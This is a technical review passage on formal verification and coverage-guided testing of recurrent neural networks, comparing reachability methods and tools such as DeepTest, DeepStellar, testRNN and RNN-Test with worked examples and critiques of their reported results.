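At five steps, the new tool was about 170 times faster than unrolling. Hosseini and colleagues claim that it is around ten times faster than the recursive program at larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps the tool was only about four times faster for each of the three limits they tested. In another task, with two or four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine. Even without unrolling, these experiments reached only short runs unless an invariant completed the proof.

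### Following a whole set of states

Star sets keep relations between numbers that are lost when each number has its own range. A star set consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, where the multipliers must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope only limits each multiplier to the range from −1 to 1. According to *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, the main advantage of stars is that a computer can easily apply a linear layer to one or cut it along a flat boundary, the only two operations a network of ReLU units requires.

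Suppose the toy network's inputs lie between −3 and 3. After the first step, an exact method has one star for x₁ ≤ 0, where the state is 0, and another for x₁ > 0, where the state is x₁. The second star keeps x₁ as a variable, so in the next step the method can cut it exactly along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. However, each cut can double the number of stars, and the method may need a cut for every unit at every step.

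*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) develops an exact and an over-approximate version of this method for recurrent networks. It reports that the exact version is 10 times faster than earlier methods and the over-approximate version 100 to 5,000 times faster. The exact version computes precisely which states the network can reach after a chosen number of steps, so it can prove a property or find real violations. The over-approximate version can only prove properties, and neither version gives a guarantee for runs longer than the chosen number of steps.

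*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) and *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) apply star sets to audio and other time series. They arrange each star as a matrix with one column per time step. A star therefore contains only sequences of one length, so inputs of different lengths need separate stars.

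Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute reachable states both forward and backward in time. Their system consists of two recurrent ReLU networks, one that controls a device and one that imitates the device's behaviour. They use hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added linear constraints and variables that can only be −1 or 1. Such a variable can record whether a ReLU unit is active, so one hybrid zonotope represents all the cases that would otherwise need separate stars.

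Each of their sets contains pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. If we restrict the starting states, we get every state they can lead to after t steps. If we restrict the later states to an unsafe region, we get every starting state that leads there. An engineer can use this backward result to decide where a run must not begin. The earlier set-based methods for recurrent networks that Zhang and Xu describe work only forwards.

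The method builds no unrolled network, but the sets it computes still take more variables and constraints to describe as the run gets longer. At each step, every undecided ReLU unit, meaning one that may be active or inactive, adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three constraints. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit how many units the method treats exactly. For the rest, it encloses the ReLU function in a triangle. It ranks the units of all layers and steps by the area of this triangle and treats those with the largest areas exactly, up to the limit. A unit with inputs between −1 and 3 has a triangle of area 1 · 3/2 = 1.5, so it has priority over a unit with inputs between −0.1 and 3, whose triangle has area 0.15. In an example with 10 hidden units, the computed set after five steps became smaller as they raised the limit. Once the limit covers all the undecided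 units, the result is exact, but only for the chosen number of steps and for the network that imitates the device, not for the device itself.

### Checking an automaton in place of the network

A finite automaton has finitely many states, so a program called a model checker can check its properties for inputs of every length. If a recurrent network reads symbols from a fixed alphabet, we can learn an automaton that imitates it and check the automaton instead.

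Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted a standard learning algorithm for this purpose. The algorithm runs the network on selected words and builds an automaton that gives the same answers on them. It then searches for a word on which the two disagree, uses it to correct the automaton, and repeats until it finds no more such words.

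In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues use the property to guide the learning. They check each provisional automaton against the property. If the automaton violates it on some word, they run the network on the same word. If the network also violates the property, the fault is real. Otherwise, the automaton is wrong about that word, and the learning continues.

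Unlike the snapshot method, this approach produces complete input sequences, so a tester can confirm every fault by running the network. A positive result is weaker because it is a proof about the automaton, which applies to the network only if the two agree on all the words relevant to the property. Random tests can provide only statistical evidence of this agreement. If about 4,600 random words reveal no disagreement, there is 99% confidence that the two differ on fewer than one in a thousand words drawn in the same way. The tests can still miss a fault that occurs only on rare or very long words.

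For example, suppose the original toy network reads only the inputs 3 and −3, and its output should never exceed 3,001. As before, the output first exceeds this limit at length 1,001, and only for the word made up entirely of 3s, one of 2¹⁰⁰¹ words of that length. An automaton that classifies every word as safe would therefore pass any realistic number of random tests up to that length, and a model checker would then wrongly report the property as proven for every length.

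## What goes wrong when test coverage is counted on an unrolled network?

Proofs about recurrent networks either cover inputs only up to a chosen length or need an invariant that a tool may fail to find, so for many networks testing is the only practical option. Testers of feed-forward networks often measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. A recurrent network uses the same neurons at every step, so a tester has to decide whether a neuron active at steps 3 and 40 counts once or twice. Unrolling the network gives each step its own copy of the neuron, so it seems natural to count it twice. But the number of copies depends on the length of the input, and the same copy may process unrelated parts of different inputs.

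### DeepTest and the Chauffeur network

*DeepTest*, a tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), looks for errors in networks that steer cars. It alters pictures of the road, for example by rotating them, blurring them or adding rain, and checks whether the steering angle changes more than it should. It uses neuron coverage to guide the search, continuing from altered pictures that activate new neurons.

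*DeepXplore* had defined neuron coverage only for convolutional networks, so Tian and colleagues extended the definition in *DeepTest*. They unroll a recurrent network and treat each neuron at each step as a separate neuron. An LSTM with 100 units that reads 10 frames then has 1,000 neurons to cover. A convolutional neuron also produces many outputs, one for each position in the image, but *DeepTest* averages them and compares the average with the threshold, so the neuron counts once, however large the image is.

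One of the networks they tested was Chauffeur, which came third in a public self-driving competition. Its convolutional part extracts features from each video frame, and an LSTM computes the steering angle from the features of the last 100 frames. Tian and colleagues changed 1,000 pictures in seven ways, with ten settings for each, which gave 70,000 new pictures. They then compared the sets of neurons that two different changes to the same picture activated, using the Jaccard distance:

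distance = 1 − (neurons active in both cases) / (neurons active in at least one case)

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no neuron in common. The median was 0.53 in the convolutional part and 0.002 in the LSTM. Tian and colleagues also measured how far each kind of change raised the number of active neurons above the number for the original picture. The median increases were:

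| Change | Convolutional part | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 neuron (0.67%) | 0 (0%) |
| Blur | 41 (28%) | 0 (0%) |
| Brightness | 100 (67%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Contrast | 120 (80%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Translation | 147 (99%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Shear | 168 (113%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Rotation | 199 (134%) | 2 (0.39%) |

Tian and colleagues suggest that coverage is harder to raise in an LSTM because the network keeps a state from earlier inputs. They did not test this explanation and left the problem to future work.

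### Was there anything left to cover?

The published numbers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that nearly all of the LSTM's neurons were active before the picture was changed. The paper lists 513 neurons for the whole LSTM, and if 2 more neurons are an increase of 0.39%, the original picture had activated about 510 of them. In the convolutional part, 199 more neurons were an increase of 134%, so the original picture had activated about 149 of 1,427, or 10%. The Jaccard distance also fits this explanation. With 513 neurons, the smallest possible distance above zero is 1/513, or about 0.002, so two changes to the same picture typically differed by about one active neuron.

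The threshold may be the reason. *DeepTest* scales each neuron's output relative to the rest of its layer and counts the neuron as active if the scaled value exceeds 0.2. Suppose the scaling maps the layer's smallest output to 0 and its largest to 1. LSTM outputs can be negative, so in a layer where they range from −0.8 to 0.8, a unit with output 0 has a scaled value of 0.5 and counts as active. In a ReLU layer, the smallest output is usually 0, so a unit with output 0 counts as inactive.

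It is also doubtful that these figures come from an unrolled count. If every recurrent unit were copied 100 times, a total of 513 neurons could include at most five recurrent units. That would be very few for the LSTM in the released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, which receives 8,960 numbers per frame. More likely, the total of 513 includes each unit only once.

In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) nevertheless took the Chauffeur result as evidence that neuron coverage is far from ideal for guiding test generation for recurrent networks. However, the guided search in the *DeepTest* experiments covered only Chauffeur's convolutional part, and the released search script also scores new pictures by that part alone. The experiments therefore show that the LSTM's coverage barely changed, but they did not test how well a search guided by that coverage would work.

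A small change in coverage also doesn't mean the network's behaviour stayed the same. Tian and colleagues found dangerous steering errors in Chauffeur, including one that appeared when they added rain to a picture. Across their test pictures, the correlation between the LSTM's coverage and the steering angle was only −0.10, compared with 0.28 for the convolutional part.

### Adding a test can lower the score

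*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer coverage criteria for feed-forward networks. A footnote suggests that a tester could apply these to a recurrent network by unrolling it to "a certain depth" and treating the whole sequence as one input. The paper does not specify how to choose the depth, and the choice is difficult when inputs differ in length.

Du, Xie and colleagues object in *DeepCruiser* that inputs of different lengths produce unrolled networks with different numbers of layers, so there is no fixed total to divide by. Suppose a network has 100 units and every test so far has 10 steps. Counting each pair of a unit and a step as one position, there are 100 · 10 = 1,000 positions. If the tests have activated 600 of them, coverage is 60%. If the tester then adds one 50-step input that activates 1,400 new positions, the tests have activated 2,000 positions out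 of 100 · 50 = 5,000, and coverage falls to 40%.

This can't happen with a feed-forward network, because its total never changes, so a new test either raises coverage or leaves it the same. A coverage-guided search relies on this when deciding which tests to keep. In the example, a search guided by the percentage would discard the long input, although it more than tripled the number of activated positions. To keep coverage at 60%, the long input would have to activate 2,400 new positions. The tester could also raise the score from 40% back to 60% by deleting the long input.

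A search could count newly activated positions instead of using the percentage. It would then keep the long input, but it would also favour long inputs in general, because an input with 50 steps has five times as many positions to activate as one with 10.

The problem is hard to avoid in speech recognition, the application that Du, Xie and colleagues studied. Their tool generates new tests by altering recordings in eight ways. Some of these, such as changing the speed or trimming silence from the ends, can change the number of steps. A tester who compared the unrolled coverage of a recording with that of its slowed-down version would be comparing percentages of different totals.

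Some criteria designed for recurrent networks still depend on input length. *RNN-Test* (2019) defines hidden state coverage as the share of hidden-state entries that have been the largest in their vector during testing. It counts the entries at each time step separately, so the total number of entries grows with input length.

Long inputs also make the count take a lot of computation. One speech recognizer in experiments by Du, Xie and colleagues has a state of 2,048 numbers, so a recording with 500 steps has more than a million positions. One *DeepGauge* criterion divides each neuron's range of values into sections. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a setting that Ma and colleagues used, this recording would require about a billion sections.

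These ranges come from the training data, so the ranges for late steps would also be unreliable. If only 20 training recordings last longer than 400 steps, the range for each copy of a neuron after step 400 comes from at most 20 examples. An ordinary value could then fall outside that range and count as a rare case.

### Step 7 of two recordings

The second paper by this group, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019), raises a different objection, which applies even if all inputs have the same length. It points out that each layer of a feed-forward network has a settled role in extracting features, whereas a layer of an unrolled recurrent network often changes role from one input to the next. For example, an early layer of an image classifier may detect edges in every picture, but step 7 of an unrolled network may process the start of a word in one recording and silence in another. A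 survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), repeats this argument to justify separate coverage criteria for recurrent networks.

All copies apply the same function with the same weights, so their role changes only in the sense that they process different parts of the input. Coverage can therefore rise when nothing new has happened inside the network. The toy network, which adds each input to its state but never goes below 0, shows how. Suppose each test has five steps and consists of the inputs 3 and −3, one after the other, with zeros everywhere else. The state then rises from 0 to 3 and returns to 0 in every test:

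| Test | Inputs | States | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0, 3, −3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 3, −3, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 60% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | 80% |

The network repeats the same steps at a later time in each test, but coverage still rises from 20% to 80%. A tester could get the same effect with speech by adding different amounts of silence to the start of one recording.

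This problem is more serious for some kinds of data than others. If a network reads centred pictures of digits row by row, step 14 always contains the middle of the picture, so the copy of the network at that step has a fairly stable role. A given step in a recording or a sentence usually has no such fixed meaning.

Separate copies can also provide useful information. With inputs between −3 and 3, for example, the toy network can reach a state of 10 at step 5 but not at step 1. A tester who combines all steps into one range loses this distinction.

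### Fixing the total

The simplest way to stop coverage from falling is to choose a maximum length in advance and always divide by the number of positions at that length. With a maximum of 50 steps, the ten-step tests in the earlier example cover 600 of 5,000 positions, or 12%, and adding the long input raises coverage to 40%.

This restores the rule that a new test can't lower coverage, but it penalizes short inputs. Tests with 10 steps can score at most 1,000/5,000 = 20%, even if they activate every unit at every step. If most real inputs have about 10 steps, a thorough set of realistic tests will get a low score, and a search will raise that score fastest by generating unusually long inputs. The score also depends on the chosen maximum. With a maximum of 100 steps instead of 50, the same tests would score 6% before the long input and 20% after it.

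Padding short inputs to the maximum length makes the coverage score less meaningful. If the network processes the filler as ordinary input, any neurons that the filler activates will count as covered. Masking, which skips the filler and passes the old state on unchanged, has a similar effect. Suppose 30 of the 100 units are active after the tenth step. Masking copies their values through the next 40 steps, so a simple count could include as many as 30 · 40 = 1,200 extra positions that no real input element activated. The tester has to leave padded steps out of the count.

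Another option is to report a separate percentage for each length. The ten-step tests would keep their 60%, and the fifty-step input would get its own score. This avoids the changing total, but every length then needs enough tests for its score to be meaningful. Delayed copies of the same event would still raise coverage within each length.

### Counting each neuron once

A tester can instead count a neuron as covered if it is active at any step of any test. The network in the example then has 100 neurons to cover, whatever the input length. Adding a test can't lower the score, and delaying an event doesn't change it. In the five-step example, the first test covers the toy network's only unit, and the other three tests add no coverage.

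Longer inputs give every neuron more chances to become active. Suppose a neuron has a 5% chance of being active at each step, independently of the other steps. A 10-step input then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of activating it at least once, and a 50-step input has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance. A few long inputs can therefore bring coverage close to 100%, after which it can no longer guide a search for new test inputs.

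Averaging each neuron's value over all steps, as *DeepTest* does over the positions in an image, makes coverage depend on input length again. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 at one step and 0 at all others, and the threshold is 0.2. Over four steps the average is 0.25, so the neuron counts as active. Over 50 steps the average is 0.02, so the neuron counts as inactive, although it responded just as strongly.

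Counting each unit once also loses the order of events. Reversing the four inputs of the first toy example changes the network's final state. But the network's only unit is active at some step in both runs, so the second run adds no coverage. A tester who relies on the score could therefore skip the second order and miss a fault that occurs only there.

According to Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the main weakness of coverage criteria adapted from feed-forward networks is that they leave out both the relation between one step and the next and internal parts such as the gates of an LSTM.

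### When every input has the same length

When all inputs have the same length, the total is the same for each of them. If a network with 128 units reads pictures of 28 rows, one row per step, every picture has 28 · 128 = 3,584 positions. Chauffeur's LSTM always reads 100 frames, so length differences can't explain the Chauffeur results. Length differences also played no part when Du, Xie and colleagues compared their criteria with *DeepTest*, because they used digit images of a fixed size.

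The alignment problem can remain. For example, Chauffeur's window moves forward one frame at a time, so a pedestrian who appears in a single frame is at step 100 of one window, step 99 of the next, and so on down to step 1. With an unrolled count, the same frame could therefore add coverage at up to 100 different steps.

Even when inputs are perfectly aligned, coverage can miss faults that depend on the order in which units activate, because it combines the results of all tests position by position. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and reads two steps, so there are four positions to cover. One test activates only A at both steps, and another activates only B. Together they reach 100% coverage, but B never becomes active after A in either test. If the network gives a wrong answer only when B follows A, both tests can pass without revealing the fault.

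## Do tests based on the hidden state find more faults?

A coverage score on an unrolled network depends on input length and on the time step at which something happens. A tester can avoid both problems by recording only which hidden states the network passes through, regardless of the time step. Du and colleagues built the tool DeepStellar on this idea, and in their main experiment it found up to 39 times as many failures as random testing. Other groups have since measured much smaller gains, and even in the original experiment the tests with the highest coverage did not find the most failures.

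### From traces to a grid

DeepStellar first runs the trained network on its training data and records the trace of every input. Even in the smallest networks that Du and colleagues tested, each recorded state has 128 numbers. DeepStellar uses principal component analysis to find the k directions in which these states differ most. It then divides the range of values along each direction into m equal intervals, which gives a grid of mᵏ cells, and treats all states in the same cell as the same state.

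The last step is to count the moves from cell to cell. If the traces left a cell 100 times and 25 of those moves went to one particular neighbour, that move has a probability of 0.25. The cells and probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next cell depends only on the current one. This chain records only where the training runs went and how often. Unlike the automata that other researchers extract for proofs, it does not reproduce the network's answers.

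The two main coverage criteria do not use the probabilities:

basic state coverage = (training cells that the tests also visit) / (cells that the training data visit)

basic transition coverage = (training moves that the tests also make) / (moves that the training data make)

A move can also end in the cell where it started.

The toy network, with its rule new state = max(0, old state + input), shows how this works. Its state is a single number, so there is nothing to reduce. Suppose the training data consist of two runs, one with three steps and one with six:

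| Training inputs | States, from the start | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 7 | low, low, middle, high |
| 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3, 0 | low, middle, high, high, high, middle, low |

The states range from 0 to 9, and three equal intervals give a low cell (below 3), a middle cell (from 3 to below 6) and a high cell (6 and above). The two runs visit all three cells and make six different moves. Three times, a run moves from the low cell, once staying in it and twice going to the middle cell, so these moves have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

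A test with the two inputs 1 and 3 goes through states 0, 1 and 4, so it visits the low and middle cells and makes two of the six moves. State coverage is 2/3, or 67%, and transition coverage is 2/6, or 33%. A second test has eight inputs: 1, 1, 2, −2, −1, 3, −3 and 0. It adds only the move from middle to low, which raises transition coverage to 3/6. The totals of three cells and six moves come from the training data, so they stay the same however long a test is. Lengthening a test gives it more chances to reach new cells and can't lower its score.

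Delaying an event no longer raises the score much either. On the unrolled network, shifting the inputs 3 and −3 along a row of zeros raised coverage from 20% to 80%. On this grid, all four sequences produce the same three moves, so the last three sequences add no coverage.

Transition coverage can also reflect the order of events. With cells one unit wide, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 take the state from the lowest cell straight to the third and then down one cell at a time. The same inputs in reverse order take it up one cell at a time. Both runs visit the same three cells, so they have the same state coverage but different transition coverage. With the wider cells of the first example, both runs stay in the low cell, so their transition coverage is the same too.

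Du and colleagues define three further criteria. Two weight each cell or move by how often it occurs in training. The third counts the cells reached by tests that were never visited in training but lie within a few cells of the visited region.

### How much the grid decides

The number of cells depends heavily on k and m. For an LSTM that classifies the MNIST digit images, the training data visit 632 cells with k = 3 and m = 10, but 194,765 with k = 6 and m = 40. With the coarser of these grids there are 6,186 different moves, or about ten per cell. With the finer one there are 213,978, or only 1.1 per cell, so the chain is little more than a list of the paths that the training images took. (The smallest grid shows a minor inconsistency. With k = 2 and m = 5 it can have only 25 cells, but the paper lists between 26 and 28 for each network.)

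The coverage of a fixed set of tests changes just as much with the grid. One hundred speech recordings cover 67.9% of the cells for k = 3 and m = 10, but 1.7% for k = 6 and m = 20. A coverage figure therefore means little without the grid, and testers can't compare figures from different grids.

Du and colleagues also use the grid to detect adversarial inputs, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They compare the cells visited by a suspicious input with those visited by a trustworthy input that has the same answer. For a speech recognizer, the trustworthy input is a synthetic recording of the network's transcript. They score the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 50%. On speech, the detector scored 89% with k = 3 and m = 10, but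 exactly 50% with k = 6 and m = 20. On digits, its best scores were between 93% and 97%, depending on the attack.

Recording length may partly explain the result of the speech test. The attacks altered ordinary recordings so that the network recognized each one as one of 11 commands. If the commands are much shorter than the original sentences, each attacked recording is much longer than its synthetic counterpart and probably visits more cells for that reason alone.

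### Six hours of test generation

The main experiment tests whether coverage helps a search find faults. The search starts with a queue of 100 digit images that the network classifies correctly. It picks an image from the queue and alters it at random in a way that should leave the digit readable. If the network gets the new image wrong, the search records a failure. If the network gets it right and coverage rises, the new image joins the queue and can be altered further.

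Du and colleagues ran this search with state coverage and with transition coverage, using k = 3 and m = 10. They compared it with random testing and with DeepTest, which follows neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Each search ran for six hours, and the figures are averages over five repeats:

| Network | Search | State coverage | Transition coverage | Unique failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | State guidance | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
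| LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| GRU | State guidance | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| GRU | Transition guidance | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| GRU | Random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

Both kinds of guidance found more failures than random testing on both networks, which is the best evidence for DeepStellar. The size of the advantage is less certain, because state guidance found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. This gap arose mainly because random testing found almost nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM. It is unclear why, since the two networks are about equally accurate and random testing reached similar coverage on both.

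The comparison with DeepTest provides little evidence about unrolling, because DeepTest also did worse than random testing, by a factor of 7 on the LSTM and 81 on the GRU. A search guided by a useless coverage score should do about as well as random testing, so DeepTest's way of choosing and altering images probably accounts for part of the gap. A fairer experiment would run the same search twice and change only the coverage score.

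The search with the highest coverage did not find the most failures. Transition guidance covered almost every move but found only half as many failures as state guidance. On the LSTM, random testing covered more moves than state guidance but found only 2.5% as many failures. Even at the same state coverage of 97.8%, the number of failures differed by a factor of two.

The length of the queue may explain some of this. State guidance keeps an image only if it reaches a new cell, so on the LSTM it could have added at most about 270 images to the queue, compared with about 5,000 for transition guidance. A search with a short queue returns to the same images more often and may collect many similar failures from each. The paper does not define what makes a failure unique. The 87,596 failures came from 100 original images, about 876 per image, and many of them could share one cause.

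The published parameter counts match networks with 128 units that read every digit image in 28 steps. The experiment therefore did not test DeepStellar's main theoretical advantage, that the total it measures coverage against does not depend on input length. Du and colleagues computed coverage for speech recordings, whose lengths vary, but did not use that coverage to search for faults.

The parameter counts also show that the recorded state is incomplete. An LSTM with 128 units carries two vectors of 128 numbers from step to step, but DeepStellar records only 128 numbers in total. Two runs can therefore have the same recorded state and still respond differently to the next input, even before the grid discards more detail.

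### Measuring change instead of position

*testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how much an LSTM's hidden vector changes at each step. It sums the vector's positive entries and, separately, its negative ones, then adds the absolute changes in the two sums since the previous step. If the vector goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.3), the positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the negative sum from −0.2 to −0.6, so the measured change is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the first and third entries trade places, both sums stay the same, so the measured change is 0 even though the vector has changed.

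In the full study, Huang and colleagues define three criteria:

- Step-wise coverage is the share of time steps at which some test causes a change above a threshold.
- Boundary coverage is the share of time steps at which some test pushes the average value of the forget gate above a threshold.
- Temporal coverage divides part of the run into five segments and labels the average hidden signal in each as low, medium or high. It then counts how many of the 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns the tests produce.

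The first two criteria have one condition per time step, so the number of conditions depends on input length, as it does for an unrolled network. To keep the number fixed, the tool pads film reviews to 500 words, with the filler at the start, and examines only about the last 100 steps. For a 60-word review, about 40 of those steps are filler. Huang and colleagues noticed that tests met the conditions more often towards the end of the reviews and suggested that short texts were the reason.

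Step-wise and temporal coverage respond more strongly than neuron coverage to variety in the test inputs. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 digit images from examples of one digit and another 5,000 from examples of all ten. Neuron coverage was 93% for the single digit and 100% for all ten, while step-wise coverage rose from 43% to 86% and temporal coverage from 38% to 79%.

The effect on fault finding was smaller. The 2019 tool deliberately did not use its criteria as search targets, because a search that aims at a score can raise it without testing the network any better. The later version adds a targeted search, which takes the tests that come closest to meeting an unmet condition, alters them and repeats. Starting from 200 inputs per task, it produced these averages over five runs:

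| Task | Tests | Step-wise coverage, random → targeted | Failures, random → targeted | Starting inputs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 52% → 100% | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 40% → 58% | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 100% → 100% | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 |
| Video clips | 10,000 | 90% → 100% | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 |

On digits, the targeted search almost doubled coverage and found 8% more failures. The last column shows a larger gain, with failures found for 32 of the original digits instead of 18. However, the targeted search also made larger changes on average, by 27% for digits and 21% for video clips, and larger changes cause more errors whatever guides the search.

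Huang and colleagues also tried to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. Their manipulated digit classifier was 98.7% accurate on clean images but gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small mark was present. Clean test images did not raise coverage beyond that of the training data. Marked images raised step-wise coverage for the digit 0 from 18% to 25%, and for 6 and 9 from 18% to 21%. On a classifier without the backdoor, marked images had no more effect than clean ones. The rises amount to only one or two of 28 time steps, but they suggest that the hidden state can reveal a fault that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

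### When random changes win

Huang and colleagues also compared their tool with DeepStellar on digits. Each search generated 100,000 tests from 100 images:

| Search | Failures |
|---|---|
| DeepStellar, state guidance | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 1,661 |
| testRNN, random changes | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted search | 1,830 |

Here random changes beat both versions of DeepStellar, and state guidance came last instead of first. The two experiments used different networks, and Du and colleagues fixed the running time, while Huang and colleagues fixed the number of tests. testRNN's random search also adds noise to each image and counts a failure only if the altered image stays close to the original. But all four searches found failures in 1.6% to 1.8% of their tests, so the choice of guidance made little difference. The random changes also reached 63% transition coverage,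 the same as the DeepStellar search that aimed to increase it.

DeepStellar's failing images differed more from the originals than testRNN's did. For the two images that Huang and colleagues examined, the average change was 0.012 and 0.010 with DeepStellar, compared with 0.006 for both with testRNN. They argue that failures close to real inputs are more likely to occur in use, so fixing them improves reliability more. By this standard, a tool that finds fewer failures can still be more useful.

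### Networks that produce text

DeepStellar's search and most of testRNN's experiments concern classifiers, where a failure is a wrong class. *RNN-Test* covers networks that produce sequences, such as speech recognizers. It counts an altered input as successful if it makes the network's output measurably worse.

The tool uses both hidden state coverage and cell state coverage. Hidden state coverage counts the entries that have been the largest in their vector. Cell state coverage applies tanh to the entries of the LSTM's cell vector, divides the possible values into five sections and measures how many entries fall into each.

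The search can run without coverage. It picks a time step and changes the input to raise the previous hidden vector and the current cell vector while lowering the current hidden vector. Normally the current hidden vector rises with the other two, so this pushes the network into unusual states. Using coverage adds a second goal of increasing entries that are close to counting as covered. For text, the search replaces a single word or character with the nearest valid one in the chosen direction.

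The experiments also include a standard attack called FGSM, which follows the gradient of the network's error. The success rates for a spelling corrector and a speech recognizer were:

| Search | Spelling | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 65% | 41% |
| Neuron coverage only | 74% | 10% |
| Hidden state coverage only | 75% | 40% |
| Cell state coverage only | 78% | 55% |
| FGSM only | 74% | 90% |
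| FGSM with hidden state coverage | 74% | 90% |
| FGSM with cell state coverage | 71% | 90% |
| RNN-Test with hidden state coverage | 74% | 100% |
| RNN-Test with cell state coverage | 76% | 100% |

Hidden state coverage alone did no better than random noise on speech. Cell state coverage did somewhat better, but neither criterion improved FGSM's success rate on either task. The complete tool succeeded with every recording, but the published results don't include a success rate for its search without coverage, so they don't show whether coverage contributed. The speech test used only 20 recordings, and the tool succeeded with two more of them than FGSM did.

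The developers stress that their criteria outperform neuron coverage by up to 97 percentage points. That figure comes from a language model on which neuron coverage produced no altered inputs. They had counted each layer at each step as a single neuron, which gave 20 neurons, and four inputs covered them all. This was a much weaker form of neuron coverage than DeepTest's, which counts every unit at every step.

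The comparison with testRNN is equally hard to interpret. RNN-Test found failures for 70% of 500 digit images with hidden state coverage and 56% with cell state coverage, while testRNN's figures were 1.3% for random changes and 3.15% for its targeted search. But RNN-Test's developers copied the testRNN figures from an earlier version of the testRNN paper, which used a different network. RNN-Test also follows a gradient and stops at the first failure for each image, whereas testRNN alters images at random and counts every attempt in its total.

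Faults are most useful if developers can use them to improve the network. After retraining with the altered sentences, the language model's perplexity on test data fell from 117.5 to 102.8, a 12.6% improvement. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a separate validation set, the improvement was only 1.2%. The experiments had started from sentences in the test data. If the retraining used altered copies of those sentences, the model had already seen text nearly identical to the test data, which would explain the larger improvement there.

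### Does higher coverage mean more faults?

There is reason to doubt that tests chosen to raise coverage find more faults in neural networks in general. A 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, cited in *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024), found that raising neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with finding defects. It also was not associated with more realistic inputs or less biased outputs. The study examined neuron coverage, so its findings may not apply to criteria based on the hidden state.

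*RNN-Test* tests this more directly by comparing coverage with performance on three recurrent networks. It reports correlations that were weakly positive or negative, but does not give the values. Coverage depended mainly on the number of inputs. With the same number of inputs, coverage differed by less than 5% between searches, while success rates on speech ranged from 10% to 100%. The paper concludes that coverage can still help a search find different kinds of failure, but that high coverage does not show that a search is effective.

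Huang and colleagues instead argue that coverage does not need to track adversarial inputs, because these are only one kind of fault. They want tests to exercise as many kinds of internal behaviour as possible, using inputs that could plausibly occur. On this view, the larger number of starting digits with failures matters more than the 8% rise in the total. The aim is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to check. If neither the number nor the severity of failures has to rise with coverage, a tester needs other evidence that the extra behaviour is worth covering.

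Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for networks that classify digits or short voice commands. For each criterion, they compared the network's accuracy on all the inputs with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the cells or moves that the criterion counts. The difference was statistically significant in all ten combinations of network and grouping method for DeepStellar's basic transition coverage, and in five of the ten for its basic state coverage.

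The statistical test shows only that accuracy differs, not in which direction, though they take it as proof of a relationship between coverage and error rate. Suppose a network is 95% accurate overall and 96% accurate on inputs that follow familiar paths. With 1,000 test sets, even this small difference would be significant, yet a tester who concentrated on familiar paths would find fewer errors. To show that coverage helps, an experiment would have to check whether, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage reveal more faults.

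### Choosing which inputs to check

Golshanrad and Faghih also replace DeepStellar's grid, using k-means clustering, which assigns each recorded state to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. The groups therefore follow the data instead of a fixed pattern. For a voice-command LSTM, 25 clusters replaced 187,660 grid cells. For a digit GRU, they report that 97% of final states were in a cluster where the network's answer for that state was the dominant one, compared with 19% for the grid. But that grid had only seven cells, while Du and colleagues used 606 for their digit GRU, so a finer grid would probably have done better.

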